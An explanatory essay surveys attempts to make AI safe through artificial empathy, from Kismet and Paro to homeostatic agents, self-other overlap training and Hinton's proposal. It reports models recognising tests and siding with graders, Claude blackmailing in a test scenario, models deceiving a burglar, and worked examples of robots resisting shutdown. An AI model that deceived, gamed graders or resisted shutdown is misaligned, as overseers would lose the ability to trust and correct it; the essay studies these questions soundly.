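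OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results from a similar idea. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, after pretraining but before the later training on feedback. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. The choice of documents made little difference in more realistic tests of chatting and acting as an agent.

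The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and nobody knows which of these differences explains the results. Anthropic's researchers say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They tested mostly small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that good advice would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. So there is good evidence that ethical training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet rely on it to do so.

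### From today's models to a superintelligence

Models increasingly recognize tests. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 recognizing that a choice between pleasing the user and pleasing the grader looks like a test, and then siding with the user. Another model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward this. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good values if the model detects that it is being tested, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at detecting this.

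Bad behaviour in a test can also mislead. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, it misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. A model that blackmails a fictional engineer might not blackmail a real one, though it would be rash to rely on that.

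Extrapolating from models that people can still correct is also risky. Extra training has changed how many of the models described here behave, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse, which is a reason to expect training to matter for more capable systems too. But these results don't show which methods would still work on a system that understood them better than its developers did. Laboratories also can't safely recreate the situation that Tarsney considers most tempting, in which an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power.

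## Robots and chatbots that recognise and display emotion

David Hanson, whose company makes the humanlike robot Sophia, argued in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that machines with general intelligence will be safe only if they understand people deeply and feel compassion for them. He thinks that once machines are truly smart, it will be too late to ask them to adopt our values, so we should already be "raising robots to be kind, loving, and giving members of our human family". Foresight Institute's *Will building humanlike robots promote friendly AI?* quotes his article at length.

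Hanson's point about timing is sensible. If Bostrom is right that capable agents would try to keep their goals, developers need to get those goals right before an agent can resist correction. The comparison with raising a child is more doubtful, because parents start with a baby whose brain already responds to smiles and crying, and some children from loving homes grow up to be con artists anyway. Hanson grants that robots don't yet have any capacity for love or compassion, and he doesn't take success for granted. *Robot Developer Warns Artificial Intelligence Developments Could Lead to Catastrophe* (Pressman, 2017) reports that he told a conference superintelligent machines were coming and might or might not be friendly.

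The engineer Pascale Fung made a more practical proposal in *Can we ever build a robot with empathy?* (2015), after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned that AI could threaten humanity. She suggested giving robots an "empathy module" so they could detect stress in your voice and offer you a hot bath and some music. She thought machines would never be intentionally malicious unless we built them that way, but she wrote that their programmers will decide whether their skill at reading emotions works for us or against us. The same module could help a robot nurse comfort a patient or a robot salesperson identify a customer who is too anxious to refuse a warranty.

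Fung imagined that a robot might one day sacrifice itself to save your life, which she called the ultimate act of empathy. That would be very good, but it wouldn't require empathy, since a fuse has none and also destroys itself to protect the house.

### Affective computing

Much of the technical work behind these hopes goes back to Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997) named the field and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". Picard proposed that computers should recognise emotions, express them and in some cases "have" them (her quotation marks).

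One of her examples is a colleague who keeps you waiting for an important engagement until you are furious. You may lash out if she finally arrives looking carefree, but forgive her at once if she is harried and apologetic. A computer that could neither read nor produce such signals would miss much of what people communicate to each other.

Picard argued mainly that emotion would make machines more competent. AI programs that followed fixed rules had proved brittle, and brain research suggested that emotion helps people perceive, decide and direct their attention. But a machine with emotions might not have the ones we want. Picard knew that giving machines emotions could go wrong, and mentioned HAL, the computer in the film *2001* that kills its crewmates, apparently out of fear.

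### How Kismet worked

Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, built Kismet, one of the best-known emotional robots. It was a mechanical head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with movable ears, eyebrows, eyelids and lips. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) explains how it worked.

Kismet had three internal drives: to interact with people, to play with toys and to rest occasionally. Each drive was a number that the program tried to keep within a target range. When nobody was around, the social drive drifted towards a state Breazeal labelled "lonely". When someone came too close or moved too much, it drifted the other way, towards "overwhelmed".

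Suppose that someone shook a toy in Kismet's face. The robot responded in four steps:

1. Its cameras picked up the toy's colour, size, speed and distance. A small program called a *releaser* classified the toy as threatening because it was too close and moving too fast. The classification could also depend on the drives. A gently moving toy counted as desirable when Kismet was trying to play, and as undesirable when it was looking for people.
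2. Another program gave the threat three scores, each between −1,250 and 1,250. In Breazeal's example, arousal is 1,200 (very exciting), valence is −1,000 (very unpleasant) and stance is −1,000 (keep away). She took the idea of attaching such scores from Damasio's somatic markers.
3. Each emotion covered its own region of these scores, and this combination fitted only fear. The program then calculated how active fear was by adding up how well the scores fitted, a fixed amount that made fear easier or harder to trigger, and a bonus for an emotion that was already active, which stopped the robot from flickering between moods. It subtracted an amount for decay, so that the emotion faded within seconds.
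4. The most active emotion took control. It changed Kismet's face at a fairly low level of activity and its behaviour at a higher one, so the robot looked frightened before it shut its eyes and turned away. This gave the person a chance to back off.

An earlier version averaged all the scores. If Kismet was tired when the threatening toy appeared, the low arousal from tiredness cancelled the high arousal from the threat, and the robot ended up mildly displeased when it should have protected itself.

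People could read the robot's expressions fairly well. Breazeal showed 17 people, 12 of them children, pictures of seven expressions and had them choose from ten labels. Their accuracy ranged from 47% for fear to 83% for sorrow, compared with 10% for guessing. In another study, five women praised, soothed and scolded the robot. When it lowered its head and looked sad, several said they felt guilty or terrible, and they often apologised.

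Only the women felt empathy in their interactions with Kismet. The robot's emotions depended on whether its own drives were satisfied, and Breazeal writes that its sorrow was meant to evoke sympathy and attention from a caregiver. Its program did not represent the women's feelings as mattering for the women's sake. Breazeal carefully put "emotion" in quotation marks when she meant the comparison with people and animals.

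### Learning empathy from a caregiver

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, thinks robots need to learn empathy. In *Towards Artificial Empathy*, Asada (2014) argues that when designers specify a robot's empathic behaviour in advance, the robot copes badly with situations they didn't plan for. He proposes that robots should develop empathy in roughly the order that animals and children do.

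The first stage is emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's emotion without understanding its cause. For example, a mouse that sees another mouse shocked when a tone sounds may later freeze at the tone, though it has never been shocked itself. Affective and cognitive empathy come next, and require some distinction between oneself and others. The last of the kind stages is sympathy, in which you can respond to someone's distress without sharing it.

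Asada describes a robot, built by Watanabe and colleagues, that learned a small part of this sequence. The robot had simple internal states and showed them on its face. A person playing a parent copied and exaggerated each expression, as parents do with babies, and the robot learned to associate the person's face with its own state at the time. It could then respond to the person's expression with a matching one.

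This is closer to affective empathy than anything in Kismet, because another person's expression affects the robot's own state. But matching a sad face is very different from wanting to relieve the sadness, and Asada acknowledges that nobody has a computational model of the whole process. His sequence also continues beyond sympathy to envy and *schadenfreude*, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune, so a robot that developed through every stage could come to feel these too. Both require recognising another person's feelings while feeling something different.

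### A robotic seal and a chess companion

The most widely tested emotional robot is Paro, a furry baby seal that weighs about two and a half kilograms. It moves its head and flippers, responds to stroking and learns its name. According to the review *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, it also uses a basic model of emotions to display states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness.

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The facilities were randomly assigned to give residents Paro, a Paro with its robotic features disabled, or their usual care. Residents with either kind of seal spent 15 minutes alone with it three times a week for ten weeks. Paro increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, but it did better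 than the disabled seal only at keeping people engaged. Some of the comfort people get from Paro may therefore come from holding something soft that looks like a baby animal.

A newer trial is less informative than it first appears. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) compared one and three hour-long sessions with Paro per week, over one month, among 85 residents of six Japanese group homes. Staff rated residents' symptoms and how much of a burden those symptoms were.

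| Average change over the month | Once a week | Three times a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of symptoms (scale of 0 to 36) | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Burden on carers (scale of 0 to 60) | +0.5 | −2.8 |

The difference in burden was statistically significant, but the difference in symptoms was not. The pandemic ended the trial early, with far fewer than the 147 people the researchers wanted. There was no group without Paro, and the residents who saw it more often had milder symptoms to begin with. The staff who gave the ratings would also have known how often they put the seal on the table. One of the researchers works at the institute that developed Paro.

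In *Modelling empathic behaviour in a robotic game companion for children* (2012), Iolanda Leite and colleagues had 40 children at an elementary school play chess with a robot that estimated some of their emotional states and responded to them. The robot's empathic behaviour generally improved the children's opinion of it. But the researchers warned that badly chosen empathic responses could have the opposite effect, and that children differ in how much empathy they want from a robot.

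### Kind words from chatbots

Chatbots can write very sympathetic messages. In *The Kindness Machine*, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments in which 556 people read about someone's good or bad experience and compared replies by AI and by humans. Participants preferred the AI replies and rated them as more compassionate. This held when the human replies came from trained crisis responders, and also when participants knew which replies were by AI.

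Later work complicates this result. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, reports that people tend to rate AI-written text as more empathetic than human-written text, but that they rate a text lower when they think AI wrote it and still tend to prefer empathy from humans. *The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues in which participants chose whether a human or ChatGPT would send them an empathetic reply. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard.

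These studies are good evidence that language models can write messages that people recognise as caring. But in Ovsyannikova's experiments, the judges read replies to other people's troubles. A reply can also impress readers without helping anyone. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* calls for research on what happens to patients, including missed diagnoses and bad advice. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) studied support from AI after minor everyday upsets and measured the effects immediately, so they say they can't tell how long the effects last or whether they extend to more serious troubles.

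One proposal for artificial empathy shows how a machine can display empathy without feeling concern. In *The Computational and Aesthetic Foundations of Artificial Empathy*, Srivastava (2016) argues that people fear AI because they imagine intelligence without feeling, and that a good future with AI requires artificial empathy. The proposed machine would detect that someone is suffering, look for a similar memory, and produce a suitable response. In the essay's example, a woman says that someone has robbed her house and taken all her jewellery. The machine replies that someone stole money from its apartment five years ago and that it remembers how stressful this was.

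The machine may well comfort her, but it has never had an apartment, and it is lying about the experience that is supposed to make its sympathy believable. Some critics would call such a display sociopathic. Even if the machine didn't invent a burglary, it could carry out all three steps without caring whether she gets her jewellery back.

### One line of code

Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory showed how easily a helpful robot can become a harmful one. For *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they put two small humanoid robots in an arena with two large buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know which button was right, and the other was an assistant that did.

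About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It worked out where the "human" was heading, predicted where both robots would end up after each action, and scored the results. Ending up at the wrong button scored about 0.08, and a metre or more away from it scored almost 1. The assistant then took the highest-scoring action if the choice made enough of a difference.

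Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that determined whose score counted:

| Version | What it maximised | If the "human" headed for the right button | If the "human" headed for the wrong button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful | The "human's" score | Did nothing | Waved and pointed to the right one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself | Went to the right button itself |
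| Aggressive | Minus the "human's" score | Pointed to the wrong one | Did nothing |

The aggressive version gained nothing for itself. It used the same predictions as the helpful version, including that the "human" would trust its advice. That trust was programmed in, whereas a real person might stop listening after losing a few times.

Like the delivery company's planning program, this robot has its goal in a separate formula, so the goal was easy to change. No single line in a language model determines whom it helps. Still, OpenAI's researchers needed only a few thousand bad examples to turn a helpful model into one that recommended robbing banks, so the difference may mostly be in how much work the change takes. The robot experiment also shows that a machine can use the same cognitive empathy to help someone and to cheat them.

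Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots check their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires laws as well as engineering. This is a fair answer to Fung's hope that machines won't be malicious if we don't build them that way, because some people would deliberately build malicious machines.

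### Robots that win people over

A machine can also display emotion to influence people. Zócalo Public Square's *Why We Should Fear Emotionally Manipulative Robots* presents a hypothetical robot at a repair shop that is arguing with a customer about a bill. The robot turns to a bystander and says that its programming doesn't allow it to lie. If it has learned which appeals persuade bystanders, it could help a dishonest owner charge for unnecessary repairs.

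Some evidence suggests that people would respond. The essay describes an experiment in which children played a game with a robot until an adult ordered the robot into a closet. The robot protested, and the children sided with it against the adult. In a study at Harvard, students let a robot into secure residential buildings just because it asked. Neither study shows that people would do whatever a robot asked, but people felt guilty when Kismet lowered its head, which suggests that a machine doesn't need to be very sophisticated to affect people's feelings.

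The essay concludes that, for now, the emotions machines can produce in people matter more than whether machines have emotions themselves. That seems right for commercial products. A company that profits when people keep talking to its chatbot has a reason to make it seem caring, whether or not this is good for them, and the more convincing the display, the harder it is for users to tell it from real care.

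### Whether reliable kindness is enough

One reply to these worries is that what happens inside the machine doesn't matter as long as it treats people well. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* says that language models don't care whether a user is suffering, but it also quotes Ong, who points out that they are available at two in the morning and are always patient. In the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders*, Ovsyannikova similarly says that AI doesn't get tired and can respond well without the emotional strain that people experience. A patient might prefer a machine that feels nothing but is always gentle to a nurse who cares deeply but may snap at the end of a double shift.

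This is a strong argument for a machine with a limited, supervised job. Paro, for example, doesn't need to love people in a care home to comfort them, and staff can watch how it behaves and switch it off if it upsets anyone.

A superintelligence that reliably treated people well, even when it could gain by harming them and nobody could stop it, would be safe to live with even if it felt nothing. But ratings of sympathetic messages can't establish that reliability, because a machine loses nothing by sending a kind message. A chatbot that comforts people only to keep them using it would have no reason to continue once it no longer needed users.

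## Attempts to give machines something of their own to lose

A chatbot has nothing to lose when it comforts someone or gives harmful advice. Some neuroscientists see this as the main problem with artificial empathy. They think a machine will care what happens to us only if things can also go well or badly for it.

Living things have to stay within a narrow range of conditions to survive, and the self-regulation that keeps them there is called *homeostasis*. You sweat when you get too hot and feel thirsty when you run short of water. Damasio, whose patients with brain damage reasoned well but made poor decisions, thinks feelings are how a mind registers how well this regulation is going.

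Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They propose machines whose basic goal is to preserve themselves by keeping certain internal variables in balance. For a robot, these might include battery charge, temperature and the condition of its body. An overheating motor would then be bad for the robot as well as for its owner.

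A metal robot that people keep charged and repaired has little need to monitor its own condition. Man and Damasio therefore suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its skin and learn its own ways of avoiding or repairing such damage. They also expect this to make robots more intelligent, because they think advanced thought grew out of the problem of keeping a body alive. The expressive robot Kismet had drives that it tried to keep within a range, but being "lonely" did not damage it.

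So far, this robot would care only about itself. Man and Damasio acknowledge that stories about robots often end badly for the people who built them. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their answer that the robot wouldn't be dangerous if it also had empathy. They suggest two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy", and the second requires "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others".

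### Making someone else's harm count

Man and Damasio developed the point with eight co-authors in *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente et al., 2023). The paper argues that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on understanding and displaying emotion while neglecting affect, and that this promotes sociopathic behaviour. To prevent such behaviour, it argues, AI must itself be vulnerable and have both cognitive and affective empathy. Damasio told Crable that reading other people's inner states isn't enough, and that an empathic AI has to act as though whatever hurts or helps them also hurts or helps the AI.

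This can be written as a simple formula:

value of an action = change in own state + *w* × change in the other's state

The weight *w* sets how much the other's state counts. Suppose a care robot is charging its battery when a patient falls. The robot would lose 2 points by leaving the charger, and helping would improve the patient's state by 6. Staying on the charger scores zero.

| Weight (*w*) | Robot's own change | Patient's change × *w* | Total for helping | What the robot does |
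| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | Keeps charging |
| 0.2 | −2 | +1.2 | −0.8 | Keeps charging |
| 0.5 | −2 | +3 | +1 | Helps |

The robot helps if *w* is more than a third. If *w* is zero, the robot can predict the patient's relief perfectly and still ignore it. In this sense, cognitive empathy alone is sociopathic. If *w* is negative, the robot would gain from the patient's pain, as the aggressive robot did in Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment.

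The formula also raises a problem for the proposal. The robot helps because of its coupling to the patient, and its own vulnerability only makes it hesitate. Without its own state in the formula, it would help at any weight above zero. Vanderelst and Winfield's helpful robot worked this way, since it maximised the "human's" score and had nothing of its own at stake.

Supporters could answer that vulnerability would help a machine recognise harm in situations its designers didn't foresee. Jonas Kaplan, a co-author, told Crable that a model flexible enough to do good things you didn't anticipate will also be able to do bad ones. A machine that knew from its own experience what damage was like might need fewer explicit rules. That is plausible for a robot that starts out knowing nothing, but less so for a language model, which has already been trained on many descriptions of what hurts people.

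### Agents that share food

Man and Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University have tested the coupling in simulations. They described the first results in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended them in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). The set-up comes from experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh.

The simplest world has two agents, each of which is either well fed or hungry. At each step, a well-fed agent has a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry, and it then stays hungry until it eats. Only one agent, the possessor, can act, either by eating or by passing food to its partner. A run ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

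The possessor learns by trial and error to reduce a number that represents need. In the coupled versions, that number is its own need plus half its partner's. Yoshida and Man trained 20 possessors in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Sees partner's hunger | Partner's need counts | What the possessor learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely shared |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely shared |
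| Affective | No | Yes | Passed food very often |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when its partner was hungry |

The possessor with no empathy had something to lose, because it could go hungry, but it still let its partner starve. Giving the machine a stake in its own condition therefore wasn't enough to make it kind.

Cognitive empathy's failure to produce sharing follows from the reward formula, so it doesn't show that coupling is the only thing that could make an agent share. Yoshida and Man point out that when only the possessor's own hunger counts, its best move is always to eat, since passing food gains it nothing and risks leaving it hungry. This is true even if it can see that its partner is hungry.

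A more elaborate world tests this better. Both agents roam a field, collect food and can feed each other. An agent that runs very low on energy can't move until the other feeds it, and accidents occasionally immobilise an agent too. Even a selfish agent has some reason to keep its partner alive, because it may later need its partner to rescue it. Only the coupled agents learned to help. But the networks were tiny, with 64 units in their main layer, and a more capable selfish agent might have learned to help too, but only for as long as a living partner was useful to it.

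In these experiments, the simulation gave the agents direct access to their partners' needs. Yoshida and Man also tried a version in which each agent's inner state produced an outward expression of five numbers. The possessor learned what its own expressions meant and interpreted its partner's in the same way. It had to fetch food and carry it along a row of five positions to its partner. Pairs survived for about 350 steps when the possessor could only read its partner's state, 2,147 when its partner's need also counted but it couldn't see that need, and up to 2,812 when it could read its partner's state and the need counted. Reading alone barely helped, since a partner that started at the ideal energy level and never ate would last about 333 steps.

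The method relied on both agents expressing their needs in exactly the same way. People and robots express needs differently, so a robot that understood people by comparing them with itself might mistake a frightened person's stillness for a sign that all was well.

### Artificial pain

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences models empathy on mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022) gives a simulated agent a simple kind of pain. The agent moves around a grid and predicts where each move will take it. If it hits a dangerous object, the damage scrambles its movements, so a command to go right takes it left. The model treats the mismatch between the agent's predicted and actual positions as pain.

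Pain also turns the agent red. Because it can see its own colour, its network of 130 simulated neurons learns to connect red with pain. When the agent later sees a trapped companion turn red, its own pain neurons fire. It then learns to touch a switch that opens an escape route, which ends the pain for both. The researchers based this task on experiments in which rats learned to free trapped companions.

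That agent had nothing else to do, so it gave up little by helping. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a competing task. It earned 10 points for reaching its own target and lost a point for every step, so it lost points by making a detour to rescue the other agent. They varied its empathy by inhibiting some of the neurons that fired in response to the other agent's distress.

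| Strength of empathic response | Rescues in every ten episodes, after training |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 10% | 0 |

With strong empathy, the agent would turn back to help even when it was very close to its own target, while with moderate empathy it helped mainly when the detour was short. The care robot's choices depend on *w* in much the same way. Zhao and colleagues give empathy extra weight in the reward because they want agents never to remain indifferent to others in distress. That is an ethical decision the designers would have to make however closely they modelled the brain.

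The model is also small, with about 16,000 parameters, and its world leaves out important ways for the agent to get relief without helping its companion. The agent responds to the colour red, and it can turn its companion green only by rescuing it. In a richer world, it could get the same relief by looking away or by painting its companion green.

People could exploit a machine like this by pretending to suffer. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that use what they have learned about their relationships with others to encourage cooperation through gifts and to protect themselves from exploitation. This could guard a machine against con artists, but if its care depended on how others treated it, people with nothing to offer might get very little.

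### Self-other overlap in language models

Researchers at the company AE Studio have tried a related idea on language models. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites brain studies in which unusually altruistic people responded more similarly to their own and other people's distress than most people do, while people with psychopathic traits responded less similarly. The researchers trained models to have more *self-other overlap*, which they define as how similar a model's internal activity is when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about others.

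The main test puts the model in a house with a burglar called Bob. Both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks the model which room to try, and sending him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception.

The researchers trained each model on pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an object and recommends a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal the object and the model recommends a room to him. The training adjusted the model to make its internal activity on the two prompts more alike. The table shows how often each model was deceptive. Before training, all three were deceptive at least 98% of the time in the treasure hunt and the escape room, two scenarios that the training prompts didn't cover.

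| Model | Bob, before training | Bob, when told to be honest | Bob, after training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral (7 billion adjustable numbers) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

These are large effects from about an hour of training for all three models. General ability fell slightly in the two larger models and not at all in the smallest. The models could still say where Bob believed an object was when his belief differed from theirs, so they hadn't lost track of the difference between themselves and Bob. The larger models improved more, but the three models don't differ only in size.

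The cause is uncertain. The paper compares the training with a request to be honest, but not with ordinary training on honest answers. Ordinary training might also have worked, since OpenAI's researchers corrected one misaligned model with about 200 good examples. In Gemma, the main measure of overlap didn't change even though deception fell sharply. The paper's researchers then looked at another part of the network and found more overlap there.

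It is also unclear how much this has to do with caring. A model that tells Bob where the valuables are is being honest with him, but it need not care about his welfare, and the owner gets robbed whether or not it does. More overlap might even lead a model to assume that other people want what it wants.

In a separate experiment with small simulated agents, the researchers could use average overlap to tell agents trained to deceive from honest ones, with perfect accuracy given at least 500 episodes. If this held for large models, it could help detect deception. Carauleanu and colleagues propose testing the training on models that conceal their intentions over long periods. They also suggest increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and those of a user, which would be closer to what Man and Damasio have in mind.

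### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed in 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026) reports that he told the Ai4 conference he doubted technology companies' efforts to keep people dominant over AI. He has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. His proposal is appealing because parents protect children who are far less capable than they are, without the children having to control them.

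Hinton's proposal met resistance when he repeated it at a summit in New York in 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes a dispute with cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of entity or a prediction tool. "Instinct" may be the wrong word if AI is only a tool, but the delivery company's planning program is also only a tool, and people's safety still depends on whether its formula includes injuries.

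Hinton has since been blunter. In September 2026, he said that AI systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not our well-being, according to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026). Sina's *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity is finished if a superintelligent AI ever cares more about itself than about protecting people.

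Hinton's condition is much stricter than the one in the food-sharing experiments. With a weight of 0.5, Yoshida and Man's possessor counts its partner's need half as much as its own. Their formula gives a hungry agent a need of about 3 and a well-fed one about 0.05. The possessor's total is therefore about 1.55 when only its partner is hungry and 3.02 when only the possessor is hungry, so it would rather its partner went hungry than go hungry itself. To meet Hinton's condition, a machine would need a weight above 1.

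The comparison with mothers has other weaknesses. Mothers evolved to care about their own children, who carry their genes, and most care much less about other people's. This is an extreme case of the favouritism that Bloom criticises in empathy. Good parents also overrule their children, and a maternal superintelligence might protect adults in ways they would hate, though Hinton could fairly reply that this is better than being dead.

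### Switching off a machine that wants to survive

Bostrom expects many machines to resist shutdown because they couldn't achieve their goals while switched off. Man and Damasio would make survival a goal in itself, so their machine would have a reason to resist even when it had no other goals left to pursue.

Empathy might outweigh a machine's reason to resist shutdown, depending on what is at stake and how much weight the machine gives to others. Suppose that shutting down a faulty hospital robot would cause it a loss of 10 points but spare its patients 15 points of harm. If the robot gives the patients' harm a weight of 0.5, shutdown scores −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, so it resists. With a weight of 1, shutdown scores +5, so it accepts. But this assumes that the robot knows it is doing harm. If it wrongly believed that its treatment was helping, it would expect shutdown to deprive the patients of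 that help, and greater empathy would make it resist harder.

People can threaten a machine that has something to lose, which might seem useful. Crable notes that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves, while AI fears nothing. But she also warns that threatening an AI with shutdown might only teach it to avoid detection.

Designers might avoid the problem by giving a machine needs but no wish to continue existing. In Yoshida and Man's simplest world, the reward depends only on changes in need, so a well-fed possessor loses nothing when a run ends. Similarly, a robot could keep its temperature in range while running but be indifferent to being turned off. This looks like the safest version of the idea, but it gives up the goal of self-preservation, which Man and Damasio expect to make machines more intelligent.

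### Whether the concern would last

EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, Hinton questioned whether the protective disposition he proposes could persist in a system able to rewrite its own code. He still thought developers had to try. "So we should make them so they really care about us," he said, adding that otherwise "we're toast".

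A good reply to this doubt draws on Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to keep their goals. A machine that cared about people would choose to keep that concern, because it would see that deleting it would lead to more harm to people.

The reply works only if the machine cares about people and not about its own discomfort. Suppose a robot has no needs of its own and weights a patient's distress by 0.5, so that when the patient's distress is 6, the robot registers 3. If it deleted this coupling from its code, it would register zero, but the patient would still be suffering. The robot therefore gains nothing from the deletion if it judges the plan by what happens to the patient. If it only wants to register less distress, deleting the coupling may be easier than helping.

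Some versions of the programme seem to give the machine the wrong motive for helping, which is to relieve its own distress. Feng and colleagues explain that their agent helps in order to eliminate the negative emotion it has picked up from its companion. People with that motive sometimes help, but sometimes they just avoid seeing the suffering, for example by changing the channel during a famine appeal. A superintelligence would have far more ways to relieve its own distress, such as sedating everyone who complained. Højmark and colleagues found that models in training increasingly sided with the grader, which is a further reason to worry that a machine would learn to pursue the signal instead of what the signal is supposed to measure.

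Even if a superintelligence's concern for others lasted, it would have to cover billions of people whose needs conflict, whereas the rescue and food-sharing experiments involved one companion with one simple need. If the superintelligence gave a weight of 0.5 to the person in front of it and 0.02 to each stranger, sparing that person 6 points of harm would count for 3, while sparing ten strangers 6 points each would count for only 1.2 in total. Equal weights would remove this bias toward the nearby person, but the designers would still have to decide how to compare one person's pain with another's loss of freedom.

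### A machine that could suffer

Man and Damasio hope to build machines with equivalents of feeling and use them to study consciousness. If such machines really felt something, running out of power or getting damaged could be bad for them in a way that matters morally. Training might involve thousands of failures, and developers could run many copies at once. People might also have a moral reason to hesitate before switching off a faulty machine, when hesitating could be dangerous.

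One possible reply is that the variables could work without the machine feeling anything. Yoshida and Man's simplest possessor had only 16 units in its main layer and is very unlikely to have suffered when it went hungry, yet it shared food when its partner's need counted. But if the variables work without being felt, a machine doesn't need genuine feelings to treat others well, and the case for building feeling machines is weaker. Man and Damasio's prediction of ethical behaviour is about a robot "already capable of genuine feeling". If genuine feeling does matter, the simulations haven't tested that prediction, and testing it would mean building something that might be able to suffer.

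## The argument that machine intelligence would improve itself explosively

People would have a better chance of catching and correcting an indifferent superintelligence if it took decades to arrive than if it took months. The main reason to expect months is Good's argument from 1965, which has roughly these steps:

1. People will build a machine that is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
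2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be a better designer than any person.
3. Since people managed to design it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
5. Machine intelligence will therefore soon leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord notes that Good leaves the repetition in step 4 implicit. Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because large teams design today's AI systems, and a machine that outdoes any one person might not outdo a whole team. Running thousands of copies of the machine would probably close this gap, if there were enough computers.

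Step 5 has a bigger problem, because the earlier steps don't establish how much more intelligent each machine will be than the last or how long it will take to build. If each machine were 0.1% more intelligent and took ten years to build, intelligence would take about 7,000 years to double.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers's 2010 version is more careful. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each claim holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something like a war, a lack of resources or a decision to stop prevents it. These timescales are long enough that you could accept the whole argument and still not expect AI to make years of progress in months.

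The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether people can extend the method that produced AI. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Writing software is a more promising method, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm.

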